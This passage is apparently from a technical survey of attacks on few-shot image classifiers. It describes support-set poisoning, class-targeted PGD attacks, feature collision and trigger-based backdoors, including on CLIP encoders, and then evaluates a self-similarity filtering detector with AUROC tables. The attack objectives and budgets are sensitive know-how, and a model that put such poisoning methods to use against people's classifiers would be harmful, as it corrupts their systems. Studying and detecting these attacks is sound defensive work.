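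Oldewage and colleagues suspected that the jointly optimised samples were too closely fitted to the first model, or to the particular clean images around them. They tried starting from a query attack, varying the clean images during the optimisation and randomly switching off parts of the extractor. None of these changes gave their attack a significant advantage over the swap attack. Their attack did work better when they prepared it using labels that the target model had assigned to the support images. The target's accuracy then fell from 43.9% to 19.2%, but the swap attack improved about as much, lowering accuracy to 21.4%.

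One of these tests is closer to what an outsider could do, because it altered only 20% of the support set. With the same very large pixel budget, the second model's accuracy fell from 55.1% to 51.7% under adversarial support poisoning and to 48.4% under the swap attack. An attacker who has to guess the feature extractor may therefore lower accuracy by only a few points, but if the user relies on a popular public model, the attacker can guess it easily.

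### Destroying one class in any company

*Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack meant to make the classifier fail on one class, such as herons, whatever the other four classes are. Tan and colleagues' 2021 paper tested the attack on more classifiers and at lower strengths.

While the attacker optimises the K supports of the target class *t*, the program draws a new set of other classes, new supports for them and new queries at every PGD step. The attacker is in effect maximising an average over tasks:

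$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{S_{-t},\,q}\Big[L\big(h(\{S_t+\delta,\; S_{-t}\},\, q),\, t\big)\Big]$$

$S_t$ holds the supports of the target class, $S_{-t}$ holds those of the other classes, and *q* is a query whose true class is *t*. If the other classes stayed the same, the optimiser might move the heron prototype only far enough for heron queries to be classified as egrets. Because new classes are drawn at every step, it has to find changes that move the prototype so far from real herons that almost any other class's prototype is nearer to them.

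The 2021 experiments covered 10 classes from miniImageNet and 25 from CUB, with 50 sets of altered images for each. The main PGD budget was 12/255 per pixel. Tan and colleagues also used a variant of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has no fixed pixel limit. It penalises the overall size of the change while raising a wrong class's score above the right one's.

They then measured two kinds of transfer. With fixed supports, the classifier receives the same altered heron photographs that the attacker optimised, but the queries and the other classes are newly drawn. With new supports, the attacker adds the optimised pixel changes to five heron photographs that were not used in the optimisation.

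With fixed supports, the attacks worked extremely well against all three classifiers (RelationNet, the Cross-Attention Network and the Prototypical Network), and success rates stayed similar when the PGD budget fell to 6/255 or 3/255. With new supports, success rates were lower, varied much more and declined more visibly at the smaller budgets. According to the 2020 paper, some classes nevertheless remained highly vulnerable. PGD transferred better than the Carlini–Wagner variant in both settings. Tan and colleagues give these rates only as bar charts, so exact comparisons are difficult.

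New supports are probably harder to attack because the Jacobian differs between images, so a change tuned to one heron photograph may move another in a less harmful direction. The attacker also never optimised for new supports, and an attack that did might work better.

Fixed supports correspond to an attacker who posts altered photographs and waits for people to download them. One set could then affect many users whose tasks include herons, even if those tasks share no other classes. New supports correspond to a program on the user's computer that adds the same pattern to whatever pictures the user supplies.

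Attacks work much better when they alter every support in a class. When Tan and colleagues altered only one of the five supports for the Cross-Attention Network, the attack success rate dropped sharply, as one would expect when supports are averaged.

When some of the altered images are used as the support set, the classifier also still labels the others correctly, often more reliably than it does with clean images. Tan and colleagues' detector relies on this side effect.

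### Feature collision

Sometimes an attacker cares about a single query. Wang and colleagues describe feature collision, an older attack by Shafahi and colleagues, as a threat to few-shot classifiers built on foundation models. The attacker takes a support image of some other class *l*, correctly labelled, and changes it slightly so that its feature vector comes close to that of the chosen query:

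$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert g(x^l+\delta) - g(x_{test})\rVert_2 + \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

The first term brings the two vectors together, and the second, with weight λ, keeps the change small. For example, an attacker who wants one particular heron picture classified as an egret alters an egret photograph until the extractor gives it nearly the same features as the heron picture. The attacker needs the feature extractor and that exact query in advance, but not the task's other queries.

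Wang and colleagues expect a linear probe to give the query the attacker's label with high probability. The probe learns to put the altered egret on the egret side of its boundary, and the heron picture ends up there too because its features are nearly the same.

One collision may not be enough to change the prediction of a classifier that uses prototypes. Suppose the query is at 3 on the line, A's prototype is at 0, and B has five supports at 10. Moving one of B's supports to 3 brings B's prototype to 8.6 and the boundary to 4.3, so the query is still classified as A. Moving two puts the boundary at 3.6, and moving three puts it at 2.9, which changes the query's class to B. An attacker who can alter only one support would have to move it past the query, to about −11. If each class has only one support, a single collision places B's prototype on the query.

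### Backdoors

A user might notice that the classifier misses most herons. A backdoor is harder to spot because the classifier works normally until a query contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Someone who adds the trigger to a query can make the classifier label it as the attacker's target class.

In *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) first tried backdoor attacks designed for ordinary classifiers. These attacks usually need a large training set in which less than 10% of the samples carry the trigger, but in a 5-way 5-shot task, altering one image per class already changes 20% of the support set. The classifier tended either to ignore the trigger or to learn it at the expense of the real classes. Many of these attacks also need wrong labels or a visible patch, which a person would easily notice among 25 photographs.

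Their own attack starts by designing the trigger, a patch of 16 × 16 pixels in images of 84 × 84. They optimise its pixels to move the features of any image as far as possible from where they were:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \sum_{x\in S} d\big(g(x),\, g(x \text{ with } t)\big)$$

Here *d* is the cosine distance. The attacker makes small changes, up to 8/255, to all 25 photographs in the support set, but never adds the patch to them. The changes move the features of target-class images towards those that the trigger produces, and move the features of other images away from them. A further term keeps each image's features reasonably close to the originals, so that the classifier still works on clean queries.

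In a classifier that uses prototypes, the corrupted support set moves the target prototype towards the trigger's features and the other four away from them. A clean query still lies nearest to its own class, but adding the patch moves a query close to the trigger's features, where the target prototype is the nearest.

The attack success rate for backdoors is the share of triggered queries that the classifier assigns to the target class. A classifier that ignores the trigger therefore scores about 20%. Liu and colleagues obtained these results on miniImageNet. Baseline++ trains a new classification layer on the support set.

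| Classifier | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline++ | 89.1% | 71.4% | 65.5% |
| MAML | 81.2% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| Prototypical Network | 60.1% | 69.9% | 61.6% |

The best older attack reached 69.8% on Baseline++ and 77.1% on MAML. The new attack's main gains on MAML are therefore in clean accuracy (63.6% versus 58.6%) and concealment. Older attacks did no better than chance on the Prototypical Network.

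The backdoor worked even better on CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder, where 99.9% of triggered queries went to the target class and accuracy on clean queries was 95.4%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's well-organised features, which leave plenty of room to place the trigger far from every normal image. Better features therefore helped the attacker here, although they reduce the harm from an unlucky draw.

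Replacing a corrupted support set with a clean one may not remove the backdoor. After ten more passes of training on clean versions of the original supports, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time on Baseline++. With clean images from another dataset, it succeeded 77.5% of the time. A Prototypical Network keeps only the prototypes from an earlier support set, so recomputing them from clean images would remove the attack.

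The attacker needs considerable access. On Baseline++, altering all 25 support images gave a success rate of 89.1%, compared with 73.8% for altering only the twenty outside the target class and 54.0% for altering only the five in it. The attacker also needs the user's feature extractor. Images prepared on a different extractor succeeded about 20% of the time, which is chance, though preparing them on several extractors at once raised this above 40%. The trigger patch also has to be fairly large, since a 6 × 6 patch worked only 36.6% of the time.

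### Later work and a comparison

Most of the figures above come from small networks. Xu and colleagues attacked a four-layer version of MAML in 2020, Tan and colleagues used extractors with four to twelve layers in 2021, and Oldewage and colleagues used an 18-layer network in 2022. None of the three groups attacked a frozen CLIP or DINOv2 model. Wang and colleagues studied those models in 2024 and found that prototypes and linear probes built on them were not robust either, although the attacker in that study had no pixel budget.

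More recent backdoor research focuses on the feature extractor itself. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes backdoors in pretrained encoders that carry over into classifiers built on them. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) reviews attacks on the type of training behind CLIP and reports that very few poisoned samples can be enough, often orders of magnitude fewer than in supervised training. *Context is the Key* (2024) examines backdoors in vision transformers that learn a task from examples in their input. When the extractor contains a backdoor, the support set can be clean, so checking the support samples for alterations would not reveal the problem.

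The results in this table are not directly comparable, because the attacks have different goals and the experiments used different classifiers and datasets.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | What the attacker knows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaAttacker (Xu and colleagues, 2020) | 1 to 10 of 25 images, up to 8/255 | The model and the support set, but no queries | One-step MAML on miniImageNet falls from 63.3% to 48.2% with 1 image and 16.2% with 10 |
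| Class-targeted attack (Tan and colleagues, 2020–2021) | All 5 images of one class, up to 12/255 with PGD | The model, those 5 images and sample data from other classes | Very high success with fixed supports and any other classes, lower and more variable with new supports |
| Adversarial support poisoning (Oldewage and colleagues, 2022) | 20% of the images in every class, up to about 13/255 | The model, the support set and labelled seed queries | Simple CNAPs falls from 78.5% to 7.2% on Aircraft and from 52.2% to 14.8% on ImageNet |
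| Swap attack (Oldewage and colleagues, 2022) | Half the support set, up to 30% of the colour range | A similar model with a different feature extractor | Simple CNAPs on CIFAR-100 falls from 40.1% to 29.9%, against 28.9% for adversarial support poisoning |
| Feature collision (described by Wang and colleagues, 2024) | One correctly labelled image, by a small amount | The feature extractor and the exact query | The chosen query is likely to receive the attacker's label from a linear probe |
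| Few-shot backdoor (Liu and colleagues, 2024) | All 25 images, up to 8/255, and a visible patch on the query | The feature extractor, the few-shot method and the support set | 89.1% of triggered queries go to the target class on Baseline++, while clean accuracy falls from 71.4% to 65.5% |

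## Detecting a corrupted set by testing it against itself

Once an attacker has altered all five heron photographs, new herons no longer match them, but the five photographs still match one another. Tan and colleagues based a detector on this. It holds back one photograph of the class, runs the other four through a filter meant to remove adversarial changes, and measures how much this changes the classifier's outputs for the held-back photograph. If the photographs are clean, the outputs should change very little. In the first version of the work, Tan and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, this is the first attempt to detect adversarial support sets in few-shot classifiers.

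### Corrupted photographs agree with one another

The detector first splits the K support samples of one class, picking one at random to act as a query and keeping the other K−1 as supports. This auxiliary split is easy with few-shot classifiers because any labelled sample can serve in either role.

If the classifier assigns the held-out sample to its own class, that sample agrees with the rest of the set. Self-similarity is how often this happens. Tan and colleagues measured it for clean sets and for sets altered with either PGD at a budget of 12/255 or their variant of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

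| Classifier | Dataset | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelationNet | miniImageNet | 69.7% | 73.6% | 81.5% |
| RelationNet | CUB | 83.4% | 94.7% | 91.9% |
| Cross-Attention Network | miniImageNet | 78.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Cross-Attention Network | CUB | 87.6% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Prototypical Network | miniImageNet | 67.9% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Prototypical Network | CUB | 84.3% | 99.8% | 98.1% |

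The corrupted photographs match one another better than the clean ones do in every row, although for RelationNet on miniImageNet the gain under PGD is only four points. A user who checked whether the heron photographs resemble one another would find nothing wrong with a corrupted set.

The earlier example on a line shows how this can happen. With class B's prototype at 10, an attacker who moves all of A's supports from 0 to about −20 makes the classifier mislabel A's queries. But a held-out support at −20 is close to the other four and 30 away from B, so the classifier labels it correctly, by a wider margin than before the attack. The five images probably do move in similar directions, because the attack optimises them jointly.

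Full agreement among five samples is not a reliable sign that a set is corrupted, because clean sets would often agree fully too. If each clean sample agreed independently 78.3% of the time, as for the Cross-Attention Network on miniImageNet, all five would agree in 0.783⁵, or 29%, of clean sets. For the same classifier on CUB, they would agree in 52%. Full agreement would be an even less reliable sign for RelationNet on miniImageNet, since it would occur in 16% of clean sets and only 22% of sets altered with PGD.

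The classes Tan and colleagues chose for the experiment may have been easier than usual. The Prototypical Network scored 84.3% on clean CUB sets, well above its 72.4% over the whole test set, even though it used one fewer support sample.

### The test step by step

Since agreement alone reveals nothing, the detector tries to break it. For one class, the procedure is:

1. Pick one of the K support samples at random as the auxiliary query, and keep the other K−1 as auxiliary supports.
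2. Classify the auxiliary query and record the C output scores.
3. Filter the auxiliary supports, but leave the auxiliary query as it is.
4. Classify the auxiliary query again, using the filtered supports, and record the new scores.
5. Add up the absolute changes in the scores, and flag the set if the sum exceeds a threshold τ.

The sum is the adversarial score U:

$$U = \big\lVert h(r(S_{aux}),\, q_{aux}) - h(S_{aux},\, q_{aux})\big\rVert_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{C}\big|\,h_j(r(S_{aux}),\, q_{aux}) - h_j(S_{aux},\, q_{aux})\,\big|$$

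Here *r* is the filter, $S_{aux}$ the auxiliary supports, $q_{aux}$ the auxiliary query and $h_j$ the classifier's score for class *j*. The scores are logits, the raw outputs before conversion to probabilities. The formula leaves out the other classes' supports, which the classifier also needs to produce C scores.

The procedure does not depend on how the attacker made the changes. The filter can simply replace each pixel with the median of its neighbours. For the figures below, the filter was an autoencoder, a network that Tan and colleagues trained on clean images to reproduce its input.

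Earlier detectors for ordinary image classifiers also compared outputs before and after filtering. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposed filtering an incoming image and checking whether the classifier's prediction changes, and *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) scores an image by the same sum of absolute changes. Both check the image awaiting classification and assume that the classifier can be trusted. That assumption fails in a poisoned few-shot task, because the suspect images define the classifier. Tan and colleagues therefore filter the supports and use one of the class's own samples as the test image.

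*Feature Squeezing* gives two requirements for the filter, and both also apply to support sets. The filter has to undo the adversarial changes, or corrupted sets will get low scores and go undetected. It also has to leave the predictions for clean images nearly unchanged, or the detector will flag clean sets.

Filtering only the auxiliary supports creates the mismatch. If the filter cleaned all five photographs, they would match again, as ordinary herons. When it cleans only four, the fifth keeps the features the attacker gave it and no longer matches the others.

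### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. The five clean herons from the first section have feature vectors (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 2). The prototypes of the other species are egret (6, 5), stork (8, 2), crane (3, 8) and ibis (10, 2). The score for a class is minus the distance to its prototype, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

The split holds out the heron at (3, 2). The average of the other four pictures is (1.75, 2), which is 1.25 from the heron. Filtering blurs those four pictures slightly and shifts their average to (1.65, 2), which is 1.35 from the heron.

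In the corrupted set, the attacker has moved every heron by (−8, −6). Real herons, which lie near (2, 2), are now 10 away from the heron prototype and only 5 from the egret prototype, so the classifier labels them egrets. The held-out photograph is at (−5, −4), and the average of the other four is (−6.25, −4), again 1.25 away from it. The filter removes most of the attacker's change from the four and moves their average to (1, 2), which is 8.49 away from the held-out photograph.

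| Class | Clean, before filtering | Clean, after | Corrupted, before filtering | Corrupted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | −1.25 | −1.35 | −1.25 | −8.49 |
| Egret | −4.24 | −4.24 | −14.21 | −14.21 |
| Stork | −5.00 | −5.00 | −14.32 | −14.32 |
| Crane | −6.00 | −6.00 | −14.42 | −14.42 |
| Ibis | −7.00 | −7.00 | −16.16 | −16.16 |

U is 0.10 for the clean set and 7.24 for the corrupted one. Any threshold between the two, such as τ = 1, separates them.

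Only the heron score changes, because this classifier scores each class separately and the filter is applied only to heron photographs. The same should be true of all three classifiers that Tan and colleagues tested, since each compares the query with one class at a time. U is then the change in the filtered class's score. In MAML, where the classes share weights, filtering the herons would change all five scores.

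### Scores or labels

In the corrupted set above, the heron score falls sharply, but heron remains the highest-scoring class after filtering. A detector that used only labels would miss the attack.

Tan and colleagues tested such a detector. It makes each of the K samples the auxiliary query in turn, filters the rest, and computes the share of auxiliary queries that the classifier does not assign to their own class *c*:

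$$U' = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_j\, h_j\big(r(S_{i,aux}),\, q_{i,aux}\big) \neq c\Big]$$

The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With five samples, U′ is 0.4 if two of the five held-out herons get another label. These are the AUROC values with the autoencoder filter:

| Classifier | Dataset | PGD, U | PGD, U′ | Carlini–Wagner variant, U | Carlini–Wagner variant, U′ |
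|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelationNet | miniImageNet | 0.999 | 0.451 | 0.979 | 0.723 |
| RelationNet | CUB | 0.997 | 0.326 | 0.974 | 0.524 |
| Cross-Attention Network | miniImageNet | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.931 |
| Cross-Attention Network | CUB | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.821 |
| Prototypical Network | miniImageNet | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.973 | 0.558 |
| Prototypical Network | CUB | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.942 | 0.782 |

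U ranges from 0.942 to 0.999 and U′ from 0.326 to 0.998. U does better in every row, even though it used a single random split and U′ used all five.

A label changes only when another class's prototype is closer than the right one, which depends on where the attacker moved the samples. Suppose the attacker moves the herons by (5, 4) instead, close to the egrets. The held-out photograph is then at (8, 6), which is 2.24 from the egret prototype. If filtering returns the other four to an average of (2, 2), the heron prototype is 7.21 away and the label changes to egret. U exceeds τ = 1 in both corrupted sets, at 7.24 in the first and 5.96 in this one, but the label changes only in this one.

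U′ also doesn't account for the classifier's labels before filtering, so it includes clean samples that the classifier gets wrong anyway. This probably explains the values below 0.5. RelationNet mislabels 16.6% of held-out samples in clean CUB sets but only 5.3% in sets altered with PGD. If the filter changes few of those labels, clean sets will tend to have a higher U′ than corrupted ones. Flagging sets with a low U′ instead would improve on RelationNet's 0.326 but reduce the Cross-Attention Network's 0.998 to 0.002. Counting only the labels that change after filtering would avoid this problem but would still miss the set whose label stays "heron".

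Counting labels is coarse too. With five samples, U′ can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so many clean and corrupted sets will tie. U can take any value from 0 upwards.

Designers of ordinary detectors face the same choice. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) describes a method by Xu and colleagues that flags an image when filtering changes the prediction by more than a threshold, and one by Liang and colleagues that flags it when filtering changes the predicted class. Comparing classes needs no threshold, but that advantage disappears in Tan and colleagues' experiments because U′ is a share and so needs one too.

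Tan and colleagues also tried two general methods for finding unusual inputs, neither of which uses a split. ODIN makes a small change to the input that raises the classifier's confidence, and flags the input if its highest softmax probability is still low. This signal is doubtful here because corrupted photographs match one another so well that the classifier may be very confident about them. An isolation forest separates data points with random cuts and flags those that need few cuts to isolate. Tan and colleagues tuned its number of trees on a mixture of clean and attacked data, an advantage their own detector lacked. Both methods did well in some settings and failed in others, whereas U with the autoencoder did well in all of them.

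### One corrupted photograph in five

In the experiments so far, the attacker controls every photograph of the class. If only one of the five is corrupted, a single random split has a one-in-five chance of holding it out. The four auxiliary supports are then clean, the filter has nothing to remove, and U stays low.

In the other four cases out of five the signal is weaker. On the line, suppose all five supports belong at 0, the attacker has moved one of them to −10, and the filter restores it perfectly without disturbing clean samples. If the split holds out a clean sample, the other four average −2.5 before filtering and 0 after it, so U is 2.5. With all five supports at −10, it would be 10. The same arithmetic gives these values for other numbers of corrupted samples:

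| Corrupted samples out of 5 | U if the held-out sample is clean | U if the held-out sample is corrupted | Average over all five splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 5 | (none clean) | 10 | 10 |

A split can miss the corruption completely only when the set has a single corrupted sample, because with two or more, at least one always ends up among the filtered supports. Averaging over all five splits fixes this, since the average with one corrupted sample is always 2, while a single random split gives 0 or 2.5. Averaging takes ten classifications instead of two, which is little extra computation for images that the user checks once. Real samples will match the table only loosely, since they don't all move in exactly the same direction and no filter is perfect.

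The blind spot also limits the AUROC of a single split. If the detector ranks corrupted sets perfectly when the corrupted sample goes through the filter, and does no better than chance when it doesn't, its AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Tan and colleagues ran this test with the Cross-Attention Network and the autoencoder filter, and the AUROC was clearly below the five-sample results. They still judge the detection reasonable, and suggest averaging over several splits to improve it. They expect results in between when attackers corrupt two, three or four samples, which fits the averages in the table.

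An attacker who alters one photograph also does less harm. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the attack success rate fell more than the detector's AUROC did.

This is less reassuring if the attacker targets only one picture, as in the feature collisions that Wang and colleagues describe. Such an attack would hardly change the attack success rate over all herons. Whether U would detect it is unknown, because Tan and colleagues tested only attacks on a whole class.

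### Changes that a filter cannot undo

A high U means that filtering changed how the classifier represents the supports. If the attacker puts a picture of a lorry among the herons, the picture still shows a lorry after filtering, so the heron prototype barely moves and U stays low. An unaltered photograph of an egret labelled "heron" would pass for the same reason, as would the genuine but misleading photographs that Agarwal and colleagues found by searching.

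Defences with guarantees, such as the one by Lai and colleagues, cover the lorry only if the attacker corrupts a limited number of samples. Tan and colleagues' detector, by contrast, gives its strongest signal when the attacker has corrupted every sample of the class.

The detector needs at least two samples per class to compute U, one to filter and one to hold out, so it can't check a 1-shot set. Tan and colleagues used five in all their experiments. The detector would probably be less reliable with fewer, because the filter slightly distorts each clean image in a different direction, and averaging over four filtered images partly cancels these distortions. With two samples, only one image is filtered, so its distortion isn't reduced.

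### Choosing the threshold

Choosing τ is difficult because a value that works well against one attack may work badly against another. *HAWKEYE* (2019) reports results for feature squeezing on ordinary images. One threshold detected 91% of adversarial images with large perturbations and raised a false alarm on 3.8% of clean images. The same threshold detected only 58% of adversarial images when the perturbations were one sixteenth as large. Lowering it to detect 90% of these raised the false alarm rate to 17.9%.

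The experiment in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* used the threshold that gave the best accuracy on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. A user of Tan and colleagues' detector could set the threshold τ from clean data alone, without having to guess which attack to expect. They would compute U for many clean support sets, perhaps drawn from the classes used to train the feature extractor, and choose τ so that U exceeds it for only 5% of those sets.

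This works if the filter affects new classes much as it affected the old ones. Tan and colleagues found that the autoencoder kept the outputs consistent for clean samples of classes it had not been trained on. But those classes came from the same datasets as its training images, so the finding is weak evidence that the same would hold for images as different as medical scans.

Each classifier also needs its own threshold. RelationNet, as Sung and colleagues designed it, gives scores between 0 and 1, so each class can add at most 1 to U. Distances in a Prototypical Network have no upper limit, so a harmless change in distance may be larger than 1.

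The trade-off between catching corrupted sets and raising false alarms depends on the AUROC. If the scores of clean and corrupted sets both followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.999 would catch over 99% of corrupted sets at a 5% false alarm rate. At 0.942, the lowest value for U with the autoencoder, it would catch about 72%. Tan and colleagues don't report detection rates at a fixed threshold, and real scores may not follow bell curves, so these figures are rough.

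The detector checks each class separately, so false alarms add up across a task. With a 5% false alarm rate per class, a clean 5-way task has a 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, chance of at least one false alarm. At 1% per class, the chance is about 5%. False alarms also outnumber true ones when attacks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 heron sets are corrupted and the detector catches them all, a 5% false alarm rate adds about 50 false alarms from the 990 clean sets, so only about one alarm in six is real.

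### After an alarm

An alarm identifies the suspect class but not the suspect photographs. The scores of the individual splits might help, but they are easy to misread. In the line example with one corrupted sample, the split that holds out that sample has the lowest score, because all the photographs it filters are clean. If all five are corrupted, the scores are about equal, so they don't help. Nobody has tested whether this pattern is clear enough to identify a single bad photograph in real images.

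Tan and colleagues let the user decide how to respond when a set is flagged. The nature reserve could throw away all five heron photographs and take new ones from another source. This takes only a few minutes, so the reserve can set a low threshold and tolerate frequent false alarms. A hospital with five scans of a rare disease, however, may have no replacements.

Another option is to keep the suspect photographs and classify with their filtered versions. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* warns against this because it may give attackers something new to exploit. It gives the example of an image in which every pixel is almost exactly mid-grey. A person sees a plain grey square, but a filter that rounds each pixel to black or white turns it into any picture the attacker chooses. The detector would flag such an image because the outputs before and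 after filtering would differ greatly, but a classifier that received only the filtered version could not make that comparison.

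## Choosing the filter for the detector

How well the score U works depends on the filter, and Tan and colleagues tried five. The filter should barely change the feature extractor's vectors for clean samples but change those for corrupted samples a lot. A filter can visibly blur a clean photograph without doing harm if the vector stays nearly the same, while another can move the vector a long way with no visible effect on the image.

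The two demands also conflict. A filter that left every image unchanged would meet the first perfectly, but U would be zero for every set. Turning every image into the same grey square would remove any attack, but it would also destroy the herons, so clean sets would get high scores too.

### Five ways to alter an image

The autoencoder behind the earlier results is the most elaborate of the five filters. Tan and colleagues first trained it in the usual way, to match the original image pixel by pixel. It detected corrupted sets poorly, which they attribute to its failure to preserve the image's features. This explanation is plausible, because the extractor can turn small pixel errors into large feature changes, whether the errors come from an attacker or from an inexact reconstruction. A reconstructed image of a heron may look right to a person but be far from the original in feature space,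 and a clean set would then get a high U.

They therefore continued the training with a second term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(0.01\,\frac{\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert_2^2}{\sqrt{\dim(x_i)}} + \frac{\lVert f_i-\hat f_i\rVert_2^2}{\sqrt{\dim(f_i)}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image and $\hat x_i$ is its reconstruction. The few-shot classifier's extractor computes the feature vectors $f_i$ and $\hat f_i$ for them, and dim is the number of entries. The weights strongly favour the features. For example, a colour image of 96 × 96 pixels has 27,648 values. If the extractor has 1,600 features, and every value and every feature is off by 0.01, the pixel term is about 0.00017 and the feature term is 0.004, which is 24 times as large.

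The autoencoder trains only on clean images, so this loss doesn't train it to remove attacks. It probably removes them because it has learned to reconstruct natural images, which contain nothing resembling an attacker's pattern.

The autoencoder needs no labels, whereas an earlier defence of this type fine-tuned its network on classification errors, which takes more labels than a few-shot user has. It does need access to the extractor and up to 150 passes through a large image collection. A new extractor requires a new autoencoder, so someone who uses a frozen CLIP for every task would need to train the autoencoder only once.

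Median smoothing needs no training and takes almost no time. It slides a 2 × 2 pixel window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. This works on changes that vary from one pixel to the next. For example, if three neighbours have the values 100, 101 and 102 and the attacker has raised the fourth to 113, the median is 101.5 and the jump disappears. Smoothing doesn't remove a change that is the same across the window, because raising all four values by 12 also raises the median by 12.

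Total variation minimisation picks pixels at random and reconstructs them by solving an optimisation problem. The optimisation keeps the solution close to the original image while penalising differences between each pixel and its neighbours to the left and above. This makes flat areas flatter but preserves strong edges, because removing them would change the image too much. The method needs no training, but it is slower than smoothing because it has to solve a new problem for every image. U can also differ between two runs on the same set because the pixels are chosen at random.

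Bit reduction rounds each colour value to a coarser scale, again without training and with negligible computation. In their main comparison, Tan and colleagues kept 6 of the 8 bits, which leaves 64 levels about 4 steps apart. Rounding then moves a value by at most 2, while an attacker may move it by 12. For example, a value of 100 becomes 101 and the attacked value of 112 becomes 113, so the change of 12 remains. With 4 bits, the levels are 17 apart, and rounding erases some changes of this size and enlarges others.

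The last filter adds random noise from a normal distribution, with a variance computed separately for each colour channel. Although it removes nothing from the image, it could still help if an altered image's features depend on a delicate pattern that noise disrupts. Adding noise takes as little computation as smoothing and needs no training, but someone has to choose its strength, and Tan and colleagues doubt that one setting would suit every task.

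### How well each filter detects attacks

These are the AUROC values for U when the attacker has altered all five supports of a class. PGD had a budget of 12/255, and CW stands for the Carlini–Wagner variant.

| Classifier | Dataset | Attack | Autoencoder | Median smoothing | Total variation | Bit reduction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelationNet | miniImageNet | PGD | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.813 | 0.415 | 0.765 |
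| RelationNet | miniImageNet | CW | 0.979 | 0.936 | 0.520 | 0.297 | 0.455 |
| RelationNet | CUB | PGD | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.756 | 0.518 | 0.779 |
| RelationNet | CUB | CW | 0.974 | 0.899 | 0.559 | 0.444 | 0.605 |
| Cross-Attention Network | miniImageNet | PGD | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.657 |
| Cross-Attention Network | miniImageNet | CW | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.007 |
| Cross-Attention Network | CUB | PGD | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.968 | 0.939 | 0.868 |
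| Cross-Attention Network | CUB | CW | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.948 | 0.972 | 0.024 |
| Prototypical Network | miniImageNet | PGD | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.357 | 0.998 |
| Prototypical Network | miniImageNet | CW | 0.973 | 0.945 | 0.960 | 0.422 | 0.902 |
| Prototypical Network | CUB | PGD | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.057 | 0.997 |
| Prototypical Network | CUB | CW | 0.942 | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.261 | 0.885 |

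Only the autoencoder and median smoothing work in every row. Smoothing ranges from 0.899 to 0.998 and trails the autoencoder by at most 0.075, even though it can be written in one line of code. The difference hardly matters against PGD, but it can matter more than its size suggests against the Carlini–Wagner variant. For RelationNet on CUB, smoothing reaches 0.899 and the autoencoder 0.974. If scores followed bell curves of equal width and the user accepted a 5% false alarm rate, smoothing would catch about 56% of corrupted sets and the autoencoder about 86%.

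Total variation minimisation does about as well as the autoencoder on the Prototypical Network, but on RelationNet it is close to chance against the Carlini–Wagner variant. Comparing scores usually beats counting labels, but with this filter on RelationNet, the label-based U′ beats the score-based U in all four settings, with values from 0.764 to 0.891.

Noise works very well as a filter with the Prototypical Network but badly with the other classifiers. A designer who tested only the Prototypical Network might have concluded that any disturbance of the support samples would work.

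Tan and colleagues also tried to improve the autoencoder for RelationNet, where its scores were slightly lower than for the Cross-Attention Network. They suspected that it did not rebuild clean images faithfully enough, so they added a third loss term that penalises differences between the classifier's output scores for the original and rebuilt images. AUROC did not change against PGD, but against the Carlini–Wagner variant it fell from 0.979 to 0.950 on miniImageNet and from 0.974 to 0.971 on CUB. They conclude that the two-term autoencoder was already good enough. Another possible explanation is that a filter that preserves the classifier's outputs more strictly may also preserve more of the attack. The differences are small enough that a second training run might reverse them.

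### When clean sets score higher than corrupted ones

With noise as the filter for the Cross-Attention Network, the AUROC was 0.007, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. A random clean set scored above a random corrupted one in 99.3% of pairs, because noise changed the classifier's outputs much more for clean photographs than for corrupted ones. The score separates the two kinds of set almost perfectly, but the detector flags the clean sets instead of the corrupted ones. If it instead flagged sets with U below the threshold, the AUROC would be 0.993.

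Tan and colleagues don't explain why this happens. It can happen whenever a filter fails to undo the attack, because U then measures only how stable the features are under a disturbance, and optimised images may have very stable features. The Cross-Attention Network compares the directions of feature vectors. Nobody has checked whether the attack made these vectors longer, but if it did, the same amount of noise would turn them less.

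The usual way of setting the threshold would not reveal the mistake, because it uses only clean sets, which don't show whether corrupted sets score higher or lower. A user who computes U for many clean sets and flags the top 5% gets the intended false alarm rate of 5%, but with an AUROC of 0.007, the detector would miss almost every attack.

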